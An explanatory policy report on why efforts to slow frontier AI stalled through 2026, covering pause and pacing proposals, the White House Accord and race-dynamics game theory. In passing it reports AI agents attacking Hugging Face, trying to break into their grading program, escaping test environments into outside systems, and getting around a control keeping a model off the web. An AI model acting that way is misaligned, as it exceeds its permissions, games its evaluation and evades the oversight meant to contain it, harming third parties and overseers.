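# Why attempts to slow frontier AI have stalled, and which institutional designs hold

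## What slowing AI means and how to tell whether an attempt has stalled

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building their successors. A few developers do this work, the best known being OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in the United States, with Chinese laboratories some months behind. Since 2023, when an open letter asked developers to pause, researchers, employees, governments and lately the companies' own chief executives have tried to slow this work. By December 2026 some companies had delayed work of their own, but there was no joint, binding limit on the pace of development that outsiders could check.

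The main argument for slowing AI is that it gives people more time to make it safe. AI systems do a growing share of the work of building more capable AI systems, which the field calls recursive self-improvement. The 1,171 employees of frontier companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) see a real risk that capabilities will advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. Opponents reply that delay also postpones medical and economic benefits, that rivals at home and in China will use the time to gain ground, and that new rules favour incumbents who can afford to comply. According to the legal publication Lawfare, startups make the last complaint even about laws that exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

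### How a frontier model comes about

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers build a model in stages, which overlap in practice. First, people, and increasingly AI agents, look for better algorithms and try them out. The developer also needs computing power from specialised chips in large data centres, and data, which teams collect, clean and strip of duplicates and harmful material. Then comes pre-training, the long run in which the model learns from an immense number of examples. The developer next fine-tunes the raw model to follow instructions, partly with examples that people have labelled by hand. Staff test the result for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, start using it themselves, and release it to customers. By 2026, using the finished model to work on its successor had also become an important step.

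A slowdown could act at almost any of these points. Chips are the furthest upstream. Only dozens of advanced factories make them, and Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) argue in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* that rival states could easily check for themselves whether production had stopped. But existing chips would keep running. At the time, the world's stock of AI computing power was forecast to grow tenfold in two years, so halting production becomes less effective the longer governments wait.

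Many proposals instead target training runs, which use so much computing power that outsiders may be able to notice them. The usual tool is a threshold, a measurable level at which a rule starts to apply. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) sketches a "pause button" that would halt all training above a set amount of computation. This would require technical limits on chips, records of where they are, and regulators with enforcement powers, and would likely fail if any of these were missing.

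Even a limit on training that everyone obeys does nothing about a dangerous model that already exists. Barnett and colleagues note that authorities would have to restrict fine-tuning or running such a model. A training limit also doesn't stop the search for better algorithms, which get more capability out of the same chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) therefore argues for limiting both algorithms and computing power, since progress would otherwise continue through whichever was left unrestricted.

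Release is the stage of AI development that the public sees. In late September 2026, OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because, its head of safety systems said, it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Such a delay protects customers and bystanders, but the company can still use the model to help build the next one. Anthropic has also temporarily limited its own employees' use of a new model, according to Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

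A waiting period deals with internal use more directly by requiring a fixed time to pass before a new model may work on its successors. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Anthropic is introducing a 14-day wait and wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests about nine months, nearly twenty times as long as Anthropic's 14 days. The rule also restricts companies more the faster AI improves, because a nine-month-old model is then further behind the newest one. People who doubt that recursive self-improvement will be rapid could therefore accept the rule, since they would expect it to have little effect.

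*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) distinguishes halting a system already in use from pacing. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most capable models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone, and worldwide access returned on 1 July. Perez describes the order as a restriction on access to finished models. Even monthly orders of this kind could slow the training of new models only by making the business less profitable.

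### Pause, moratorium, pacing, delay and ban

A pause is a temporary stop to a defined activity. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI paused the training of its latest models in September 2026, after its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. A moratorium is a pause that a group, funder or government declares for everyone in a field. Barnett and colleagues outline one example, a worldwide stop to making new AI chips.

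Pacing means deliberately slowing the rate of progress without stopping it. The AI Futures Project gives an example in which companies could keep training models but would have to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish, leaving about 5% for making models more capable. The group uses the word loosely, though, and counts a complete temporary pause as the simplest form of pacing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), excludes such a pause, writing that pacing "does not mean halting model training". Two people who endorse pacing may therefore support very different policies.

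A company's own delay binds nobody else. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had moved the pre-training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that no particular incident had prompted the decision. OpenAI's September pause was also one company's decision, so the two categories overlap.

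A ban prohibits an activity with no fixed end date. The proposed treaty on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) comes closest to this, since its halt might need to last more than five years. A ban need not cover existing AI. *The Closing Window* (2026), for example, describes a prohibition on further frontier development that leaves current systems running, on the grounds that they are not catastrophically dangerous. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) observes that most proposed restrictions are meant to end eventually, because broad restrictions give up benefits for as long as they last. There is therefore little difference between a ban and a very long moratorium.

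The labels are a poor guide to what someone is proposing, so it is more useful to ask which activity stops, for whom, and until when. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Yet Ortutay reports that in the same essay he favours blocking the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds until safety and security have improved to match, which is a pause for a developer at the threshold.

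### Four steps from a call to a lasting restraint

Attempts to slow AI differ most in how far they get. Four steps mark the distance:

1. Someone makes a call for restraint.
2. The parties agree on terms.
3. Someone gives up something they would otherwise have done.
4. The restraint survives pressure.

An attempt has stalled when it is stuck between two of these steps. A week-old call has not stalled, and neither has a negotiation that is still making progress.

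Powerful people can call for slower AI development without agreeing on terms for it. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) recounted how the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another on 12 September 2026. At the end of that month, six AI companies and President Trump signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). A company can have excellent audits and an attentive board and still train at full speed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the bargain as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord may yet improve safety practice, but it left the companies with a call to slow down and no agreed terms for doing so.

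It is harder to establish whether a developer has given anything up, because that depends on what would have happened otherwise. A developer that postpones a training run it was not ready to start has lost nothing. Anthropic put off pre-training and moved more than 100 employees to security, alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) and related work, which looks like a real sacrifice if the November date was firm. However, outsiders have mainly the company's word for the original schedule. Its shares rose on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). That suggests investors did not see much of a loss, although a share price is a rough measure of how much a six-week delay hurts a company's competitive position.

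Pressure can come from a rival's new model, falling revenue or a government that wants speed. In the week that OpenAI paused its training, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Pauses are meant to be temporary, so one has failed only if it ended because of such pressure and not because its condition was met. OpenAI's September pause was its second in three months. The earlier one followed a cyberattack by its own agents on the AI company Hugging Face in July, and *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) described how the company shifted resources towards safety. Training must have restarted between the two pauses. The new safeguards may have justified restarting, but only OpenAI judged whether they were good enough, so outsiders could not easily tell whether the company had met its condition or given in to pressure.

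Anthropic's delay reached the third step without passing through the second, because the company made no agreement with anyone else. Acting alone is attractive because it needs no negotiation and can start at once. But the people who impose such a delay can also lift it, and competitors can keep working in the meantime. If several developers each delay at different times and for their own reasons, the lead (the time by which one is ahead of its nearest rival) may pass from one to another while the frontier advances much as before. *Coordinated Pausing* examines a joint scheme, in which the discovery of sufficiently dangerous capabilities in one developer's model would lead the other developers to pause too. Amodei similarly distinguishes between what Anthropic can do by itself, what companies in democratic countries must do together, and what requires agreement with authoritarian governments.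 He adds that some of the coordination between companies is legally difficult without government support. He hopes that other companies will follow one company's example, but until they do, a delay by one company is evidence about that company rather than the industry.

### The working parts of a slowdown

Any attempt to slow AI has to settle who must take part, what they promise, how they make decisions, what threshold applies, what happens when someone crosses it, who checks, and what the penalty is for a breach. A scheme can define some of these parts well and leave others out. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that one company's framework included a commitment to "pause development when necessary" but gave too little detail on what would trigger the pause. The reverse also occurs, when everyone can see that a model has passed a danger level but there is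 no rule for what to do next.

A conditional commitment is a promise of the form "if this happens, we will do that." It becomes an automatic trigger when the consequence follows unless somebody steps in, and an override is the power to step in. Verification means that someone other than the party that made the promise checks whether that party keeps it. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who does this checking from inside, with access like an employee's. Defection means continuing at full speed while others hold back.

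Set side by side, Anthropic's delay and the compute-share plan of the AI Futures Project fill in the parts very differently:

| Working part | Anthropic's delay | Compute-share plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Anthropic | All US frontier companies |
| What they promise | No pre-training of the next model before January | Minimum shares of computing power for customers and for published safety research |
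| Who decides | The company's leadership | The US government |
| Threshold | Leadership's satisfaction with safety and security progress | Measured capability, including that of unreleased models |
| Consequence | A longer delay | The government adjusts the shares |
| Who checks | Embedded evaluators whom Anthropic invited | Outside auditors with extensive internal access |
| Cost of a breach | Loss of reputation | Government penalties, not yet specified |

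The plan exists only on paper, while Anthropic has in fact put off its training run.

The parts also depend on one another. Under the compute-share plan, an auditor would have to decide whether an experiment was safety research or a disguised effort to make models more capable, which the AI Futures Project expects regulators to find very difficult. The group therefore changes the promise so that companies must publish the code and results of everything they run on the safety share, with limited exceptions. A company that did capabilities research there would pay for all of it and give its competitors the benefit. The auditor would then mainly check that companies had published their work. In the long run, the group prefers a ceiling on the risk each company may create, such as a 1% chance per month of existential catastrophe. That rule limits danger directly rather than speed, but it relies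 on assessors' judgement, and the group warns that companies will press assessors to find their systems safe.

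## The joint calls to slow down, 2023 to 2026

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for a pause that included all the main developers and that outsiders could verify, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Elon Musk, but the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not.

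No leading developer paused, and no government declared the moratorium. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. The letter therefore got no further than the first of the four steps, a call. Its draft terms included a minimum length, a threshold and a demand for verification, which made them more definite than those of most later calls. The threshold was the weakest of these terms because OpenAI had not published how much computing power it used to train GPT-4, and nobody can be sure before a training run how capable the new model will be. A rival that wanted to comply would have had to guess whether its next model would cross the threshold.

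Amodei, who now argues for slowing down, still thinks doing so made little sense in 2023, because he doesn't see what anyone would have done with the time. The models of that year could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. His point is plausible for alignment research, but the signatories also wanted time to write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit, and to build up regulators. Neither task needed a more capable model. Three years later, more than a thousand employees of frontier companies wrote that the world still "lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow the field on purpose.

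The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, had no time limit. The one-sentence statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can do so safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. Bengio signed again, and so did Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of modern AI. Signatories from outside AI included the Republican strategist Steve Bannon, the former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. More than 100,000 other people also signed.

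The sentence attracted such a broad coalition partly because it left so much open. It did not specify who should impose the prohibition, who would judge whether scientists agreed, or how to tell in advance whether a system would be superintelligent. A developer could agree with the whole sentence and still train its next model, on the grounds that the model would not be superintelligent. No government adopted the prohibition, so this call also stopped at the first step.

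### Calls from inside the industry

By the summer of 2026, calls to slow down were coming from the people who build frontier AI, and they asked for less than earlier calls had. In June, Anthropic called for an option to pause. *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' statement, followed in July and made a similar argument, that society may need "the option to buy time". Researchers can sign it whether they think today's pace is about right or reckless, because supporting the option doesn't require wanting to stop now.

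The signatories ask only that the US government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" with which the world could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The word "automated" limits the request to AI systems that do AI research. No company, including the signatories' own employers, would have to train less or release models later, and a decision to use the tools could wait until they existed.

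The signatories were more remarkable than the request. They included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, and several of Anthropic's founders, including Amodei. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. In game theory, a fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Until then, a research chief who privately favoured a slowdown could have assumed that rivals' research chiefs did not, but that was harder to assume after they signed.

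Some of the 1,171 signatories wanted more than the shared text, which was closer to the least that all of them could accept. Schulman hoped the laboratories would start designing ways to coordinate before the government became involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" in which nobody is willing to stop alone, and called for coordination to slow it.

By December, Washington had not acted on the request in any way that could slow development. The White House had set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauded. But the president rejected broader cooperation in early October, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). The joint statement did influence the industry. Amodei used its title for his own plan two months later, and within hours OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was using the phrase too.

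### Nine hours in September

Amodei gives two reasons for his change of mind. The first is that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly, he writes, because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second is the July incident at Hugging Face, in which a large group of OpenAI's agents, without being told to, attacked targets unrelated to their task. They also tried to break into the program grading their work. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a similar group, more capable but no better aligned, might be able to take over much of the internet.

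Other companies had problems like OpenAI's. Mascellino reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta disclosed an incident of its own. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction. Public attention to AI risk surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. The midterm elections were less than two months away, and Berkowitz describes legislators pleading with the Speaker to keep the House in session so they could act on AI.

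Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. Washington time on 12 September. An hour later Musk wrote that "Dario is right". At 12:30 p.m. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and at 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed working through. Berkowitz notes that Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls. Musk had signed the 2023 letter, but that was before he had announced an AI company of his own, whereas the limit he endorsed in 2026 would apply to him.

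The four men had endorsed an essay, three of them in a post on social media. None of them said how much development should slow, when the slowdown would begin, or how anyone would measure it. Under Amodei's plan, companies in democratic countries would agree on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", but he gives no figure. The one firm commitment that day was Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators, which Amodei calls the key step in making any pacing commitment verifiable. The September call had more powerful backers than any before it, but it set no limit for evaluators to check.

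In an interview released the same day, Altman said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. The delay may well have made caution easier, since a stock market listing puts pressure on a company to grow. It also meant going without the money a listing would raise, but it did not leave OpenAI short of funds. By the end of the month, Basu writes, the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

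### The White House Accord, clause by clause

On 29 September, seventeen days after Amodei's essay, President Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI, and that same day he ordered federal agencies to use the term. Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta signed, as did Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes the chips most developers use. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for his company while Altman gave the keynote at its developer conference.

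The terms fit on one page. They open with a declaration that every company is "responsible for developing its own technology safely". webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) goes through what comes next, four layers of controls and audits for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and how well aligned they are, during training as well as deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that they don't hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
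2. **An internal checking team.** The company gives a team the power to make sure that the controls work as intended and that someone fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** An independent party assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the people running the controls and from the auditors, and see to it that the company fixes what they find.

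The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices as models improve. In a closing clause, they said that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and committed to the steps whether or not that happens.

None of these clauses limits the pace of development. The repeated duty to fix problems comes closest, since a serious fault might take months to fix. But the company has no duty to stop training in the meantime, and no clause lets an auditor or a director make it stop.

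The Accord is also weak as a safety agreement. webindia123 reports that companies "must" put the layers in place and Mascellino writes that they "should", but the difference hardly matters because breaking the Accord carries no penalty. Trump called the document morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the six companies had already adopted several of the practices. Those practices had not always worked. OpenAI disclosed in August that the model behind the Hugging Face breach had got around an internal mechanism for keeping it off the web.

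On the four-step test, the signatories reached agreed terms, but the terms covered safety checks rather than speed. The checks may have required some of them to spend new money on auditors or set up a new board committee, both modest concessions. The regular meetings might eventually lead to more, because Amodei's plan depends on companies coordinating with the government's support. He told reporters that the Accord was only "a start". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, treated it as complete and wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

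By November, Amodei was writing that the Accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators. That reading is generous, because an auditor who visits once a year and reads what the company provides would satisfy the outside-audit clause but would see far less than an evaluator working inside the company with an employee's access.

### Trump's changing position

Trump rejected a milder document in the spring, before he signed the Accord. Several companies had planned to send executives to the White House on 21 May to see him sign an order on frontier AI. According to Fortune (2026), he cancelled the event because he disliked the text, although it described only a voluntary collaboration. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and said, "I don't want to do anything that's going to get in the way".

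He signed a version in June without a ceremony. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet on the order, describes a voluntary framework under which the government would give trusted partners secure early access to certain frontier models to strengthen their cybersecurity. The order also forbids using it to require a licence or permit to develop or release a model. Yet that same month the Commerce Department issued its order restricting access to Anthropic's models. The administration was evidently willing to compel a developer when it saw a threat to national security, but it had not accepted the pace of development as a reason to do so.

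Trump's remarks in the autumn were harder to reconcile. Two days after the chief executives' declarations, he dismissed fears that AI would destroy humanity (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*). Two weeks later he signed the Accord and compared it to a constitution. Even then, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). In early November, according to Reuters, Trump said he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. Later that month, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that the United States opposes "any form of robust regulation".

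Between May and November, Trump became more willing to talk about AI's dangers and endorse safety measures, but he kept the condition that nothing should cause the United States to lose its lead over China. A binding limit on the pace of AI development would be hard to reconcile with that condition unless China accepted one too.

### What changed by December

On 30 November, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Anthropic announced a training delay of at least six weeks and the transfer of staff to safety work. These are the clearest changes in practice after the September call. At the same time, Amodei set out principles for a federal law, covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He presents the company's own actions, including a 14-day waiting period, as first steps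 towards obeying such a law before it exists.

AI companies kept releasing new models in the meantime. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, reported in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* that the model, released on 18 November, was Google DeepMind's fourth in seven weeks. The firm ranked it third in the world, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version of the model that OpenAI had held back in late September. All three models came out after their makers had endorsed a slower pace.

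Releases are a poor measure of whether the endorsements were empty, because a model that reaches customers in November may have finished most of its training before September. Amodei had also warned that progress would "still seem fast" under his plan. A real slowdown that began in September might not show in the release record until well into 2027, and until then it would look the same as a broken promise.

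OpenAI's developer conference is more telling, because it shows what a company chose to promote after the call. Basu writes that on the day of the Accord, OpenAI presented a wide range of products designed to make AI more persistent, capable and independent. During the keynote, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Those decisions came before Altman's endorsement, so they do not show that he broke his word. But they are evidence against self-policing, on which the Accord relies, because the company's staff had found the problem and its leaders had not acted.

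### Tactics, or too little

On the night of 12 September, Sacks challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, everyone would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop". Regulatory capture is when an industry turns the rules meant to restrain it to its own advantage, in this case by using the cost of compliance to keep out new competitors.

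The charge of election tactics now looks weak, at least against Anthropic, because the company announced its delay almost four weeks after the 3 November election, too late to influence the result. The delay also partly meets Sacks's challenge, since no law required it. But six weeks is short, and he had challenged OpenAI as well as Anthropic.

Regulatory capture is harder to rule out. When Amodei promised to admit embedded evaluators, he also asked governments to require the same of other frontier companies. A company that sincerely feared being overtaken by careless rivals would ask for this, but so would one that wanted to raise its rivals' costs. Berkowitz suggests a motive between the two, that putting safety first in public may be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it did not choose. Warnings to investors, such as the mention of "catastrophic or existential risks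 to humanity" in Anthropic's leaked share prospectus, do not settle the question, because companies list every conceivable danger in such documents to protect themselves from lawsuits. A better test is whether the rules Anthropic wants would constrain Anthropic. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would, probably more than it would constrain a small company with no frontier model.

Other critics think the calls ask for far too little. Senator Bernie Sanders was already pushing in early September to force a pause and ban the most advanced AI, a position much closer to the 2025 statement than to anything the chief executives endorsed. On this view, pacing still lets companies build the systems they describe as dangerous, only somewhat later. No such ban had become law by December.

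Amodei answers that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. If Anthropic came to believe otherwise, he adds, "we would stop". This commitment has no threshold and no outside judge, so its value depends on how far one trusts the company to notice that it was wrong. The claim that a ban is infeasible is also partly self-fulfilling, since a ban is harder to pass when the leading developers oppose it.

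His own numbers create a more awkward problem for his position. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well. He also writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, or else Chinese projects will pull ahead. That lead is a matter of months. Pacing among American companies could therefore provide only part of the time he wants. The rest would have to come from stricter export controls that lengthen the lead or from China agreeing to slow down too.

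## Why each developer and country waits for the others

Four industry leaders endorsed a slower pace in September 2026, and none of them set a limit. Perhaps they did not mean it, but each could have been sincere and still had good reason to wait for the others.

### Two games that differ in one number

Suppose two developers each choose whether to slow down or race, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives one developer's payoffs, which are numbers for how good each outcome is for that developer. The other developer faces the same table.

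| | The rival slows | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 5 or 3 | 2 |

If racing alone gives 5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A developer does better by racing whether its rival slows (5 against 4) or races (2 against 0). Both therefore race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 4 they would get from both slowing. Trust doesn't help, because even a developer that is certain its rival will slow gains by racing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the industry this way.

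If racing alone gives only 3, the game is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag together but are each tempted to leave and catch a hare. Each developer now wants to do whatever its rival does. Let *p* be the probability that the rival slows. Slowing gives 4*p* on average, and racing gives 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Slowing is at least as good as racing when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, or *p* ≥ 2/3.

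More rivals make a slowdown harder. Suppose a developer has three rivals, and any one of them can spoil the slowdown by racing. If each independently holds back with probability *q*, all three hold back with probability *q*³. For the developer to hold back, *q*³ must be at least 2/3, so *q* must be at least about 0.87. If the developer thought each rival had an 80% chance of holding back, it would race, because the chance of all three holding back would be only 51%.

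Real rivals don't decide independently, though. A law that binds them all, or an accident that frightens them all, makes them more likely to move together, so the trust required in each falls back towards 2/3. This is one reason to prefer a common rule to separate promises.

Which game the developers are in depends partly on what they believe. A company that thinks it can keep a very powerful model under control will value winning at 5, while one that expects any winner to lose control will value it much less. A race can start even if only one company has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Its rivals know that it will race whatever they do, so they race too, because racing gets them 2 and holding back gets them 0.

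Penalties can make racing less attractive. A fine of 2 on a developer that races alone cuts its payoff from 5 to 3, and a fine of more than 2 on all racing makes slowing the better choice whatever the rival does. Repeated rounds can also help. Suppose a rival slows until the other developer races once, and then races forever. With a payoff of 5 for racing alone, a developer does better to keep slowing as long as it values each round at least a third as much as the one before. But this works only if the rival notices the cheating and still has time to respond. A company that secretly used AI to speed up its own research might win before anyone retaliated.

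### Whether a shared disaster deters anyone

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which players deploy early however large the catastrophe would be. By contrast, *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a country does not serve its own interest by racing to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. It attributes the prisoner's dilemma view to those who favour racing, and argues that racing adds to the risks, may bring smaller gains than expected and makes opponents more likely to race. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, likewise argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

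Whether a developer should race depends on how much danger one more racer adds, and this is where the two sides disagree. We can take the disaster out of the table and count it separately, as a loss of *D* to everyone, with probability *r* if only the rival races and *R* if both do. A developer that stays out expects −*rD*, and one that joins in expects 2 − *RD*, so staying out is better only if (*R* − *r*)*D* is more than 2. If the disaster is just as likely with one racer as with two, *R* − *r* is zero and no disaster is bad enough to deter anyone. If a second racer adds ten percentage points to the risk, staying out is better for any loss above 20. A company that believes it is more careful than its rivals can persuade itself that it adds no danger by joining.

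### The race to the precipice

The best-known model of how rivalry creates that danger is in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. It assumes that several teams race to build the first transformative AI and that caution slows a team down. Each team has a capability *c*, set by chance between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. According to the summary in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), a team's score is *c* − *s*, the highest score wins, and a disaster leaves every team with 0. The winner avoids disaster with probability *s*.

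A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0, a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1, it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all developers know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's safety. For the runner-up, winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ, and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*). It therefore accepts second place as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*, so the leader can set its safety that high, up to the maximum of 1, and still win. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity (*e* = 1), the risk of disaster is 70%. If enmity is half as strong (*e* = 0.5), the risk falls to 40%.

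More teams generally make things worse in this version of the model, because the best two are closer in ability. The average gap between them is μ/(*n* + 1) for *n* teams. If μ and *e* are both 1, the average risk is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. A larger μ, which means ability counts for more relative to corner-cutting, widens the gap and lowers the risk.

Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that knowing teams' capabilities can increase the danger. If two teams with the same values of μ and *e* know neither their own capability nor each other's, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the risk is 50%. If both capabilities are known to both teams, the risk is 67%. Teams that know they are nearly equal cut their safety almost to zero, and the extra caution of leaders who know they are far ahead doesn't make up for it.

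This result concerns knowledge of how capable rivals are, so it is not an argument against all openness between developers. It does not cover knowledge of whether a rival has kept a safety promise, because the teams in the model cannot make binding promises. Public rankings of models come closer to providing the dangerous kind of knowledge than an embedded evaluator's report would.

The percentages depend on invented inputs and are not forecasts. The model also has a single round, one winner and a disaster that hurts everyone equally, all questionable assumptions. *To regulate or not* (2019) drops some of them. In its model, development takes multiple rounds, safe players spend more and move more slowly, and the risk falls only on the players who ignore safety. That last assumption gives careless players a selfish reason for caution, but it fits a faulty product better than an AI system that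 escapes everyone's control. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* uses the original model to examine a promise by companies to share extreme profits. Such a promise could lower *e*, since losing to a rival that shares its winnings is less painful.

### How much delay the lead can pay for

A leader can slow down alone for a while without being overtaken. Amodei applies this to countries, arguing that democracies can slow only by as much as their lead over China. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) puts the best Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download, about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The research group Epoch AI found a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, October 2026). The Hoover Institution's *America and China* gives American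 laboratories an overall lead of six to nine months.

Anthropic has adopted a waiting period of 14 days and wants the law to require one of 60 to 90 days. The length of these periods in model generations depends on how a generation is defined. The Decoder reported the release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and Fable 5.2 followed about five months later, on 9 November. But Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks that autumn, or roughly one every two weeks.

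| Delay | Share of a 3-month lead | Share of a 6.5-month lead | Generations, at one every 5 months | Generations, at one every 2 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 15% | 7% | 0.1 | 1 |
| 60 days | 66% | 30% | 0.4 | 4 |
| 90 days | 99% | 45% | 0.6 | 6 |

The five-month figure is more useful because several of the fortnightly releases were probably variants of the same underlying model. By that measure, even the longest delay is shorter than one model generation, but it would use up almost all of a three-month lead.

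A waiting period sets a developer back by less than its full length, because researchers keep working with the previous model in the meantime. If the new model would make research 20% faster, 90 days with the old one achieve as much as 75 days with the new one, so the developer loses about 15 days. If it would double the speed of research, the loss is 45 days. The developer can lose time again with every generation, so even small delays could use up a short lead after several rounds.

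The size of the lead is uncertain too. Raschka's comparison leaves out unreleased models on both sides. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks on which capabilities a country is supposed to lead, by how much and for how long, and why a small advantage in models should amount to military domination. The choice of capability matters in practice because the estimated lead is three months overall but six or seven in cybersecurity. A government that mainly feared cyberattacks could delay about twice as long before losing its lead as one that looked at the overall scores.

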